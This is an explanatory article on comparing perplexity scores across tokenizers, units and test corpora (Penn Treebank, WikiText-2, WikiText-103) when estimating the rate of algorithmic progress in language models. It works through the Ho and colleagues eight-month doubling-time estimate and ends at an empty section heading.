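# Comparing perplexity across tokenizers and test corpora when estimating language model progress

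## How perplexity becomes a rate of algorithmic progress

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. Perplexity condenses the probabilities the model gave to a test passage into one number, and lower is better. Papers on language modelling have reported this number for many years, often on the same few test texts. Researchers can therefore use it to compare old and new models when they estimate how fast training methods have improved, apart from the growth in computing power.

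The best-known result of this work is that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. This estimate is based on perplexity scores from about 200 papers, which used different tokenizers, evaluation procedures and training data.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a model predicts. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary and can be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. One common scheme is byte-pair encoding, described in the University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides. The vocabulary starts as the set of characters in a body of text. The procedure finds the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens, adds that pair as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the designer chose. Frequent words tend to become single tokens, and rare words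 tend to be split into several. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *N-gram Language Models* that a model with such a vocabulary has no unknown tokens, because it can build any word from smaller parts, down to single letters.

Take the sentence "The water is blue", with each word as one token, and suppose a model gives the four words these probabilities as it reaches them:

| Token | Probability | Negative natural log |
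|---|---|---|
| The | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| water | 1/8 | 2.079 |
| is | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| blue | 1/4 | 1.386 |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product, 1/256. Such products shrink as a text gets longer, so texts of different lengths are compared by their average loss per token. The negative logarithms of the four token probabilities add up to 5.545 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), and dividing by four tokens gives a cross-entropy loss of 1.386. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, and e to the power 1.386 is 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the model had given "blue" a probability of 1/2 instead, the loss would have been 1.213 and the perplexity 3.36. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

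On real text the numbers are larger. Jurafsky and Martin trained three very simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The model that used no context had a perplexity of 962. Using the preceding word lowered the perplexity to 170, and using the preceding two lowered it to 109. Perplexity works best for comparisons like this, where one team trains all the models on the same text and tests them on the same words.

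Jurafsky and Martin set two conditions for comparing models by perplexity. Developers must build each model without knowledge of the test text, because such knowledge makes the perplexity artificially low. The models must also use identical vocabularies. A single laboratory can meet both conditions fairly easily, but someone who collects scores from hundreds of papers has to use the scores as reported, whether or not they meet the conditions.

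### The data and the equation

For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers, each with a reported perplexity on at least one of three test corpora: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. Penn Treebank is a long-established benchmark, and the two WikiText corpora are made from Wikipedia articles. The researchers ran the tests themselves for 25 models. Their equation requires each model's test perplexity, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and training dataset size. All four were available for about 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023. Because models from the same paper tend to resemble each other, the main analysis kept at most three per paper, which removed roughly another fifty.

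They also excluded some kinds of model, including those that look up stored text while predicting, those compressed after training, and those trained on another model's outputs, because they expected these to respond differently to size and data.

The equation starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how loss falls as models grow, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

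Here L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training dataset. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from having finite data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two errors shrink as N and D grow.

Ho and colleagues made three changes. They dropped E, which their data could not pin down. They let both remaining terms shrink exponentially with publication date. And they gave A and B separate values for each corpus. In slightly simplified notation, with t for the years since a reference date, the result is

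L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b·t)

The estimate of progress comes entirely from the coefficients a and b, which the paper writes as α and β with the subscript "year". If two models have the same size, amount of data and test corpus, but one came out three years later and has a lower loss, the fitted equation can account for the gap only through a and b.

A and B have separate values for each benchmark, so each corpus gets its own baseline level of loss. These constants are needed because some text is easier to predict, and a low loss can mean a good model or an easy corpus. For this reason, there is no way to answer a question Lascarides asks in *FNLP lecture 6*, a set of University of Edinburgh slides, about whether a cross-entropy of 5.2 is good. With the constants, losses on Penn Treebank and WikiText-103 don't have to be on the same scale. The exponents and year coefficients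 are common to all three corpora, so the fit yields a single rate of progress.

They compared around 90 variants of this equation by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting each variant to the rest and predicting the loss of the missing one. The version above was among the better performers, with an R² of about 0.91 on the held-out models. Another variant did very slightly better, but it had two more parameters and gave a separate rate for each corpus.

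### From coefficients to a doubling time

To turn a and b into a statement about computing power, ask how much extra data would have lowered the loss as much as t years of progress did. The data term can be rewritten as B / (D · e^(b·t/β))^β. So t years of better algorithms do the same work as multiplying the dataset by e^(b·t/β), and by the same reasoning they do the same work as multiplying the parameter count by e^(a·t/α). Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is roughly 6 × N × D. The two growth rates therefore add, and "effective compute" grows at a rate of a/α + b/β per year. The time it takes to double is

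T = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

The doubling time is how long it takes better algorithms to achieve as much as doubling training compute would. The compute-equivalent gain of a single improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given score.

The coefficients in the March 2024 preprint are a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. For parameters, a/α is 0.059 per year, and for data, b/β is 0.900 per year. The sum is 0.959 per year, which gives a doubling time of ln 2/0.959 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The paper's headline figure is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The figures differ because Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to 100 random resamplings of their data and reported the median doubling time, which need not equal the one calculated from the coefficients above.

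Nearly all of the measured progress in this calculation appears in the data term, but the resampled fits do not establish that it belongs there, because the intervals for a and b each include zero. Fits with a high estimate of one have a low estimate of the other, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable.

The other feature is the size of the exponents. With β at 0.040, a year of progress lowers the data term by only about 3.5 percent. Getting the same reduction from more data alone would take about 2.5 times as much, because doubling the dataset lowers the term by less than 3 percent. Small exponents in a denominator turn modest changes in loss into large multiples of compute, whatever caused the change.

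Extrapolation increases the multiples further. Ho and colleagues estimate the total gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023 at around 22,000 times, compared with roughly a million times from the growth of physical compute. A gain of 22,000 times requires 14.4 doublings, but at 8.4 months per doubling, nine years allow only 12.9, or a gain of about 7,400 times. The larger figure corresponds to a slightly shorter doubling time of 7.8 months, which they obtained in the preprint by pooling the ten best-performing variants. Even at that pace, 14.4 doublings take a little over nine years. They acknowledge that no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000. A separate calculation attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in predictions to scaling and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

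Even if every score is right, people disagree about what the rate means. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, seems to gain more over its predecessors as models get larger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post that draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, argues that this makes the eight-month figure mostly an artifact of method, because a field that switched to transformers once and then only scaled them up would still show years of "algorithmic" improvement.

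### Why the published interval is wider

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, appeared as a preprint and later in revised form at NeurIPS. Both abstracts estimate that compute requirements halve about every 8 months, but the preprint gives a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months and the published version a 90% interval of around 2 to 22. The published interval is wider despite its lower confidence level because it comes from a pool of estimates from many equations, while the preprint's interval comes from the preferred equation alone.

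| Doubling time in months | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Preferred equation, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Preferred equation, 90% interval | not given | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Pooled equations, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Pooled equations, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |
| Pooled equations, 90% interval | not given | 1.7 to 22.5 |

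(The main text of the published version labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval. The abstract and an appendix both treat it as a 90% interval, and a footnote has the wider range of 0.9 to 24.6, which fits the 95% level.)

Compared like for like, both intervals widened, though by less than the abstracts suggest. An appendix to the published version gives two reasons. The first is that Ho and colleagues changed how they pooled results. The preprint pooled the ten best combinations of an equation and a regularization strength, the setting that controls how strongly the fit pushes coefficients towards zero. In the published table of prediction errors, the ten best combinations use only four different equations. The revised method includes each equation once, at its best setting, so the pool now includes equations whose results differ from those of the best performers. The revised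 interval arguably reflects the uncertainty better, since the data do not identify one equation as correct.

The second reason is that they rechecked the dataset and corrected errors. The resulting change was well within the uncertainty they had already reported, as they say, but it was not small. The preferred equation kept its form, but its median estimate of the time for required compute to halve fell from 8.4 months to 6.1. The yearly reduction in compute therefore rose from 2.7 times to 3.9 times. Most of the shift came from the data term's exponent, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030, while its year coefficient hardly moved, from 0.036 to 0.038. The exponent is the divisor in the rate, so a smaller exponent gives a faster rate.

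The pooled range runs from a doubling every 22 months, which is growth of about 1.5 times a year, to a doubling every 2 months, which is 64 times a year. Ho and colleagues advise scepticism about the fast end. Epoch AI, the research group to which most of them belonged, still gives 5 to 14 months in its online summary of the work, so both ranges remain in use. Anyone who quotes an interval for the eight-month figure should specify the version, the confidence level and whether it covers one equation or many.

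### What the year coefficients can absorb

All of these intervals treat the recorded losses as correct, and so cannot reveal systematic errors in those losses. The resampling shows how much the estimate depends on which models are in the dataset, and the pooling shows how much it depends on the choice of equation.

The effect of such a flaw on the estimate depends on its pattern. If every score on Penn Treebank is too low by the same proportion, the benchmark-specific constants absorb the difference and the estimated rate doesn't change. If scores are off at random, the fit gets noisier. But if recorded losses drift downward over the years because testing habits changed, the drift alters the estimates of a and b, and therefore the doubling time, because nothing else in the equation changes with time. Ho and colleagues write that researchers "might have adopted more favorable evaluation schemes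 over time", though they judge the measured gains too large for such changes to explain.

A different tokenizer can lower the perplexity of the four-word sentence without any improvement in the model's prediction. Suppose the tokenizer splits "water" into two tokens, and the model gives the two together the same probability of 1/8 as before. The sentence's probability is unchanged, so the total loss is still 5.545 nats. But that loss is now divided by five tokens instead of four, so the loss per token drops from 1.386 to 1.109 and the perplexity from 4 to 3.03. If the second score came from a later paper, with a model of the same size and the same amount of training data, the regression would count the whole difference as algorithmic progress.

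## What the Penn Treebank and WikiText scores measure

Scores from different benchmarks reflect differences in text as well as in tokenizer. Anyone who gathers scores on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 needs to know what each corpus contains and how its makers processed the text before release.

*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced the two WikiText corpora and compared them with Penn Treebank. The counts below come from that paper and include punctuation marks and line breaks where the corpus keeps them.

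| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | *Wall Street Journal*, 1989 | Wikipedia | Wikipedia |
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Validation tokens | 73,761 | 217,646 | 217,646 |
| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Share of tokens outside the vocabulary | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

### Penn Treebank

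The Penn Treebank began as a collection of English text that linguists annotated with grammatical structure. Language modellers use only the words, nearly always in a version that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues prepared in 2010. In *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011) assign sections 0 to 20 of the newspaper text to training, 21 and 22 to validation, and 23 and 24 to testing. They add that many researchers already used this split with the same 10,000-word vocabulary, which was unusual in the field. That agreement is a large part of why the benchmark lasted.

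The preparation of the Penn Treebank text put every word in lower case, deleted most punctuation, replaced each number with the letter N, and put a marker at each line break. It kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced every other word with a single unknown-word symbol. A typical passage reads "the federal government has had to pump in $ N billion". A model tested on this text never has to predict a capital letter, a particular number or a rare surname. About one token in 21 is the unknown-word symbol, and a model gets full credit for predicting that symbol without having to predict the word it replaced.

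The training set is also very small, at 930,000 words. A network with tens of millions of parameters can memorize much of it, so much of the work on this benchmark in the 2010s was on regularization, techniques that keep a model from fitting its training text too closely. Scores from those years therefore partly measure how well a method learns from scarce data. Such gains may not carry over to models trained on a single pass through billions of words.

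The Penn Treebank also has a character-level version. In *Subword Language Modeling with Neural Networks*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues split the same words into characters, which produced a test set of about 442,000 characters. The character-level models they tried scored between 1.37 and 1.57 bits per character. These results carry the same corpus name as the word-level perplexities, so anyone collecting scores has to keep them apart.

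### WikiText-2 and WikiText-103

Merity and colleagues built WikiText because they found Penn Treebank unrealistic. They used only articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated Good (23,805) or Featured (4,790), so the text is better edited than Wikipedia as a whole. They removed sections that were mainly lists and replaced mathematical formulas with a placeholder, but kept case, punctuation and numbers. Their tokenizer split numbers at the comma, so "8,600" counts as three tokens.

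WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share the same 60 validation articles and 60 test articles. WikiText-103 uses all the remaining 28,475 articles for training, while WikiText-2 uses 600, so WikiText-103 provides about fifty times as much training text.

The vocabularies also differ. Merity and colleagues discarded any word that occurred fewer than three times, and far more words meet that threshold in a corpus of 103 million tokens than in one of two million. Some rare names in the test articles appear only as the unknown-word symbol in WikiText-2 but are written out in WikiText-103, where the model has to predict them. The two tests therefore differ somewhat, even though the articles are the same.

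Ho and colleagues give the typical vocabulary for WikiText-2 as roughly 22,000, but the original figure is 33,278. One of their robustness checks adds a term proportional to the logarithm of vocabulary size, and the natural logarithms of the two figures differ by 0.41. If the check used the lower figure for every WikiText-2 model, the error would be the same for all of them, and the benchmark-specific constants would have absorbed most of it. The mistake matters more for anyone who uses the figure to convert scores or to decide whether a paper used the standard vocabulary.

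### Published scores, 2011 to 2022

The table below gives test perplexities for a few well-known models. The n-gram model predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the preceding text, and an LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that help it hold information for longer. The figures for the n-gram model and the first recurrent network come from Mikolov and colleagues, and those for the large LSTM and the pointer sentinel LSTM come from Merity and colleagues. Each model's developers published the remaining figures: Grave and colleagues for the plain LSTM, Merity, Keskar and Socher for AWD-LSTM, Dai and colleagues for Transformer-XL, Radford and colleagues for GPT-2, Brown and colleagues for GPT-3, and Hoffmann and colleagues for Chinchilla.

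| Year | Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 | Trained on the corpus's own training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 5-gram model | 141.2 | – | – | Yes |
| 2011 | Recurrent network | 124.7 | – | – | Yes |
| 2014 | Large LSTM | 78.4 | – | – | Yes |
| 2016 | Plain LSTM | 82.3 | 99.3 | 48.7 | Yes |
| 2016 | Pointer sentinel LSTM | 70.9 | 80.8 | – | Yes |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | 65.8 | – | Yes |
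| 2019 | Transformer-XL | 54.5 | – | 18.3 | Yes |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 35.76 | 18.34 | 17.48 | No |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 | – | – | No |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | – | – | 7.16 | No |

The last three models split text into parts of words. Some papers on such models divide the loss by the number of words, and others by the number of tokens. GPT-3 has no WikiText entry because its developers trained it on Wikipedia and so left out the Wikipedia-based tests.

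The trend depends on which results are compared. In 2011, Mikolov and colleagues combined many models, including several recurrent networks that kept learning during the test, and reached a perplexity of 79.4 on Penn Treebank. A single LSTM reached 78.4 three years later. The best result of each year therefore barely improved between 2011 and 2014, while single-model perplexity fell by more than a third.

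The last column matters more. Until about 2019, a score on one of these corpora normally came from a model trained on the matching training set. GPT-2's developers instead trained it on web pages and tested it without further training. Its scores on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 are nearly equal, as expected, because the two corpora share the same test articles. The plain LSTM of 2016 scored 99.3 on WikiText-2 and 48.7 on WikiText-103. Most of that gap must come from the difference in training data, although the difference in vocabulary has the opposite effect. Training on outside text helps much more when the corpus's own training set is tiny. GPT-2's perplexity was 34 percent below Transformer-XL's on Penn Treebank, but only 4 percent below on WikiText-103.

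These scores are obsolete as measures of the best current models, but they remain reference points. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code, kept both Penn Treebank and WikiText-103 among its sources. Researchers who compress language models, for instance by storing the weights with fewer bits, were still reporting WikiText-2 perplexity in 2025 to show how little a model had lost. This use is sound because the models before and after compression share a tokenizer, a test procedure and their training data.

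### Why raw scores cannot go into one pool

The plain LSTM results from 2016 show most simply why perplexities from different corpora shouldn't be pooled. The same kind of model scored 82.3, 99.3 and 48.7 on three corpora that year. If one paper had reported only the 99.3 and another only the 48.7, the second paper's model would appear twice as good in a pooled dataset.

A model trained on more data can still have a higher perplexity if the test is different. Mikolov and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on 930,000 words, and it scored 141.2 on Penn Treebank. They trained the same kind of model on 37 million words of newspaper text for a larger speech-recognition task, where its perplexity was 212. They warn that perplexity depends on the training and test data as well as on the model, with values above 1,000 on hard tasks and below 100 on easy ones.

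Lowering perplexity by 20 percent takes a 4.8 percent cut in loss if the starting perplexity is 100, but only a 3.6 percent cut if it is 500. The same reported 20 percent improvement in perplexity is therefore a different percentage improvement in loss on corpora with different starting perplexities. A regression on loss avoids this particular problem.

Corpora differ partly in their irreducible loss, the term E in the scaling law. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) estimated E for six modern training corpora by training 88 models on each, all with the same tokenizer, and fitting a scaling law to each set. E was 0.86 nats per token for a corpus of source code and 2.15 for general web text, so the best possible perplexities would be about 2.4 and 8.6. Neither Penn Treebank nor WikiText is among the six, and the estimates are extrapolations, which the researchers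 call fundamentally difficult. Some of the gap may also reflect how much code or prose one token covers. Still, the gap is more than ten times the gain from a year of algorithmic progress, which Ho and colleagues estimate lowers perplexity by around 10 percent, or about 0.1 nats.

Differences in formatting can also affect perplexity, even when texts cover similar subjects. Magnusson and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered web pages had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another with overlapping content. The second collection contained a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset papers, which the filters had probably removed from the web pages. Models trained on more varied sources showed no such spike. Penn Treebank's formatting is also unusual, though much less so, with lower-case text and N in place of every number. A model trained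 on Penn Treebank learns this convention during training, while a model trained on the web has to work it out during the test.

Common words also weigh heavily in the average. Magnusson and colleagues found that about 5 percent of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for roughly half of its total loss. Each frequent token is easy to predict, but these tokens occur so often that small gains on them can outweigh large gains on names and technical terms. The size of this effect depends on the mix of words, which differs between a financial newspaper and an encyclopedia.

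### What the benchmark-specific constants absorb

Ho and colleagues account for these differences by giving each corpus its own values of A and B. These constants are multipliers, though people often describe such constants as a fixed offset for each benchmark. The fitted values in the March 2024 preprint make the data term about 19 percent larger on Penn Treebank, and about 10 percent larger on WikiText-2, than on WikiText-103. The parameter term is the same on Penn Treebank as on WikiText-103 and about 6 percent larger on WikiText-2.

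A single multiplier can correct for a proportional difference in loss, but not for a fixed difference in nats. Suppose a quirk of the text adds 0.3 nats to every Penn Treebank loss. That is 6.7 percent of a loss of 4.5 but 10 percent of a loss of 3, so no single multiplier fits both old and new models, and improvement on that corpus looks proportionally slower than it was. A multiplier also can't correct for a uniform percentage error in perplexity, because cutting every perplexity by 10 percent subtracts 0.105 nats from every loss.

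The preprint tests for this by adding a true offset for each corpus. The doubling time becomes 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 18.7, which is close to the main result. This offers limited reassurance, because the fitted offsets are so small (zero for WikiText-103, 0.105 nats for Penn Treebank and −0.044 for WikiText-2) that the new equation is nearly the same as the main one. The offset represents irreducible loss, and a value of zero would mean that an ideal model could predict every word of Wikipedia with certainty. The data were insufficient to estimate the real value.

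Neither kind of constant changes the slope. If extra parameters or data reduce loss faster on one corpus than on another, the shared exponents α and β will be a compromise between them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that slopes differed between corpora, but not greatly. Doubling the number of parameters cut the parameter term by 26 percent on general web text and by 32 percent on source code. The differences were larger when they tested models on text unlike the training data. Models trained on web pages improved steadily on web text, but with diminishing returns on code.

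Ho and colleagues tried an equation with separate exponents and year coefficients for each corpus. Its best mean squared error on held-out models was 0.0510, compared with 0.0486 for their preferred equation and 0.0522 for one with no corpus-specific terms. This is weak evidence that the slopes are equal. A mean squared error of 0.0486 means that the preferred equation's predictions of a model's loss are typically off by about 0.22 nats, roughly twice the effect of a year of progress. With errors that large and only 231 models, a moderate difference in slope would be hard to detect.

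A single constant per corpus also cannot describe a corpus whose scores came to depend mainly on outside training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared more than 6,000 model checkpoints by plotting each one's loss on one body of text against its loss on another. Models with the same training data fell on nearly the same curve even when their architectures differed, and tokenizers generally made little difference with loss measured per byte. Different training data moved the curve substantially. Two models that predict web pages equally well can therefore differ on another text purely because their training data differed. There is no reason to expect a Penn Treebank constant fitted mostly to LSTMs trained on that corpus to suit GPT-3.

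The equation includes training dataset size, which should account for some of the change. But all models trained only on Penn Treebank have the same dataset size, about 930,000 tokens. On that benchmark, the regression can estimate the effect of more data only by comparing those models with later ones trained elsewhere, which differ in much more than dataset size. The exponent β comes largely from comparisons like this one, and because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, an error in β also affects the doubling time. Ho and colleagues expect the change of training sets to have a minor effect because most models in their dataset had trained on larger outside corpora. That is hard to reconcile with their own count of 127 non-transformer models, mostly recurrent networks, and 103 transformers, since recurrent networks of the period usually trained on the benchmark itself.

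Papers also changed which corpus they reported. WikiText did not exist before September 2016, so the evidence on progress from 2012 to 2016 comes almost entirely from Penn Treebank. This change would not bias the estimates if the slopes and rates of progress were the same on both corpora, because the constants would account for the difference in levels. But if better algorithms lowered loss by 3 percent a year on Penn Treebank and by 5 percent a year on WikiText-103 throughout the period, a single pair of year coefficients would blend the two rates. A regression that allowed a break at the start of 2017 would then show a sudden acceleration that had not happened.

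One result in the preprint fits this pattern. Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. The earlier and later rates differed very markedly when that year was 2017, but usually only marginally for the other years. Ho and colleagues note elsewhere that data before 2017 are sparse, which could produce the same result by chance, and a real change in the field is also possible. Anyone with the dataset could help separate these explanations by repeating the test on Penn Treebank alone, using only models trained on its own training set, because that group includes models from before and after the break with no change of corpus or kind of training data.

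## Converting scores to the same unit: words, characters and bytes

Two scores on the same corpus can be in different units, because some papers on subword models (those that split text into parts of words) average the loss over words and others over tokens. Converting between them is simple arithmetic, but it requires the corpus's word and token counts, which papers do not always give.

### One total loss, several averages

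Let S be a model's total log loss on a test text, in nats. S is fixed for a given model, tokenizer, text and test procedure. The common measures divide S by different counts, and some then exponentiate the result or convert it from nats to bits.

Suppose a tokenizer splits a 100,000-word text into 130,000 subword tokens. The text takes up 550,000 bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding, which uses one byte each for unaccented English letters, digits, spaces and common punctuation marks, and two to four bytes for other characters. Suppose also that a model's total loss on this text is 330,000 nats.

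| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level perplexity | e^(S / tokens) | 12.7 |
| Word-level perplexity | e^(S / words) | 27.1 |
| Byte-level perplexity | e^(S / bytes) | 1.82 |
| Bits per character | S / (characters × ln 2) | 0.87, if every character takes one byte |
| Bits per byte | S / (bytes × ln 2) | 0.87 |

Two formulas convert a token-level perplexity directly, without going through S:

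bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(token-level perplexity)

word-level perplexity = (token-level perplexity)^(tokens / words)

In the example, there are 130,000/550,000 = 0.236 tokens per byte. A perplexity of 12.66 per token is log₂(12.66) = 3.66 bits per token, or 0.87 bits per byte. There are 1.3 tokens per word, so the perplexity per word is 12.66^1.3 = 27.1. An easy mistake is to multiply the perplexity by 1.3 instead, which gives 16.5.

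Suppose a second tokenizer, with a larger vocabulary, splits the same text into 110,000 tokens, and a model that uses it has a total loss of 320,000 nats. Its token-level perplexity is 18.3, much worse than the first model's, but its word-level perplexity (24.5) and bits per byte (0.84) are both better. The second model makes fewer predictions, and each one is harder because each token covers more text.

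*Apples to Apples?* (2026) found this effect in a controlled experiment with 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. The test sentences had the same meaning in every language. Models with smaller vocabularies ranked better on perplexity whatever the language, because their tokenizers cut the sentences into more pieces. Across languages, bits per byte was biased towards those whose writing takes more bytes, with a rank correlation of −0.94 between a language's score and its byte count. Bits per byte can therefore be used to compare tokenizers only when the test text is the same.

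Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *The Languini Kitchen*, use byte-level perplexity, which they call "normalised perplexity", and write that it also allows comparison across different problems, such as natural language and code. That claim is too strong, because some texts have more irreducible loss per byte than others, and changing the unit doesn't remove that difference.

Conversion also can't undo the tokenizer's influence on the model. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that any reversible tokenizer preserves the total entropy of a text source, which is the loss an ideal model would have. But a real model learns from the tokens it receives, so its total loss can depend on how the tokenizer split the training text. Bits per byte therefore still favours some tokenizers, and Magnusson and colleagues recommend it only where researchers can't give all the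 models the same vocabulary.

The formulas make it possible to compare the character-level and word-level results on Penn Treebank. The test set has about 442,000 characters and 82,431 word-level tokens. The best character-level score, 1.37 bits per character, therefore converts to a word-level perplexity of about 163, and the worst, 1.57, to about 342. Even the best character-level model was worse than the 2011 5-gram model, which had a perplexity of 141. The difference of 0.2 bits per character between the best and worst scores roughly doubles the word-level perplexity.

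### Word-level scores from subword models

WikiText comes already split into words and punctuation marks, so everyone who uses it can divide by the same count. *Megatron-LM* (2019), a paper on training large transformers across many processors, describes the conversion for WikiText-103. The paper sums the loss over the test set's 270,329 subword tokens, then divides by 245,566, the number of tokens in the original word-level split. (Merity and colleagues counted 245,569, a difference too small to matter.) Exponentiating the result gives a word-level perplexity that readers can compare with earlier work.

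There are only 1.10 subword tokens per word in this case, but the exponential magnifies the difference. A word-level perplexity of 20 is equivalent to a token-level perplexity of 15.2, which is 24 percent lower. Ho and colleagues attribute a 10 percent fall in perplexity each year to better algorithms, so confusing the two units would look like more than two years of progress at that rate.

*Megatron-LM* also removed the artificial spacing around punctuation in WikiText, because its model had not seen such spacing in training. It used a reversible procedure and counted the words before applying it. Counting words by spaces in the restored text would have given a lower count. For example, WikiText splits the number 8,600 into three tokens, but the restored text has it as one word. A lower word count raises the word-level perplexity even though the total loss is the same.

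Some papers use different units for different corpora. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) converts its WikiText-103 scores to perplexity per word, for comparison with previous research, but reports perplexity per subword token for its other two corpora, one of books and one of news. Anyone who copies scores from such a paper has to check the unit for each corpus.

Using the right divisor does not guarantee a match with a published score. In a GitHub issue reposted by Lightrun as *Perplexity number of wikitext-103 on gpt-2 don't match the paper*, a user tried to reproduce the published WikiText-103 score of the smallest GPT-2 model. The user divided by the original number of tokens, following a comment by Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's developers, and got 48.4 instead of 37.5. The difference probably came from another part of the test, such as how each side prepared the text.

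#### The models that Ho and colleagues tested

The lm-evaluation-harness, a program from the research group EleutherAI that many researchers use to test language models, avoids the token as a unit. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write that it reports word-level perplexity, byte-level perplexity and bits per byte. (They print two formulas for bits per byte. The first has an extra minus sign and would give negative scores, so readers should use the second, which starts from perplexity.)

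Ho and colleagues used this program for the 25 models they tested themselves. They describe all the scores in their dataset as token-level, but tokens are not among the units that Biderman and colleagues list. The label could still be correct in a loose sense, because a "token" of WikiText or Penn Treebank can mean a word or punctuation mark in the released corpus. It is therefore unclear from the label whether the 25 scores are averages over those words and punctuation marks or over each model's own subword tokens.

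The simplest explanation is that they copied the harness's word-level perplexity, in which case the 25 scores are in the same unit as the older word-level results. If they converted the output to subword tokens, the scores are too low to compare with those results, by about a quarter at a perplexity of 20. A difference that large would be easy to detect by running one of the 25 models through the same version of the harness and comparing the word-level output with the score in the released dataset.

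The same question applies to the scores Ho and colleagues took from other papers. They acknowledge that the switch from words to subwords may exaggerate progress from the first GPT models onwards, and cite an LSTM whose perplexity fell by about 30 percent when its developers changed the vocabulary but not the architecture. At 1.10 tokens per word, the ratio in *Megatron-LM*, dividing the total log loss by tokens instead of words would lower a word-level perplexity of 50 by 30 percent without any improvement in prediction.

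### Steps for a published score

1. Identify the unit. A vocabulary of 10,000 on Penn Treebank, 33,278 on WikiText-2 or 267,735 on WikiText-103 points to a word-level score. For a subword model, look for a statement that the researchers divided by the original number of words or tokens. If a paper ranks a subword model against older word-level results, its authors may have converted the score, but the ranking alone doesn't prove it. Where a paper gives only a "loss", check whether it is in nats or bits.

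2. Recover the total loss. Multiply the natural logarithm of the perplexity by the number of units. Transformer-XL's word-level perplexity of 18.3 on WikiText-103 has a logarithm of 2.907, and multiplying by 245,569 words gives about 714,000 nats. For a score in bits per character or per byte, multiply by the number of characters or bytes and then by ln 2. If a paper gives separate scores for parts of a corpus, add up the losses and the counts before dividing, because a plain average of the scores gives short parts too much weight.

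3. Count the bytes of the original text. Take the count from the test file itself, and use the same count for every model. WikiText offers a choice between the released file and a version with normal spacing, which is shorter, so the record should specify which one the count refers to. For Penn Treebank the original newspaper text is not an option, because the standard preparation deleted punctuation and replaced rare words. The count has to come from the prepared file.

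4. Deal with missing counts. If the tokenizer is public, run it on the test text and count the tokens. If it isn't, use a range of plausible ratios and carry the range through the analysis. If the unit itself is unclear, either leave the score out or run the analysis under both readings.

The range in the last step can be wide. On the WikiText-103 test set, *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* uses about 261,000 subword tokens, or 1.06 per word, while *Megatron-LM* uses 1.10 per word. Suppose a third paper reports a token-level perplexity of 15 and gives no token count. Its word-level perplexity would be 17.8 with the first ratio and 19.7 with the second. This gap is about as large as a year of algorithmic progress. A ratio from a different corpus would be even less reliable, because names, numbers and unusual formatting affect how many tokens a tokenizer produces.

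A regression like the one Ho and colleagues used doesn't require converting every score to bytes. Going from nats per word to bits per byte multiplies every loss on a given corpus by the same number. The benchmark-specific constants are also multipliers, so they can absorb this change, which then affects only how much weight each corpus has in the fit. They can't absorb a mixture of units within one corpus, so all WikiText-103 scores need to be in the same unit. The word is often the most practical choice because most of the older papers already use it.

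### Several ways to cut the same text

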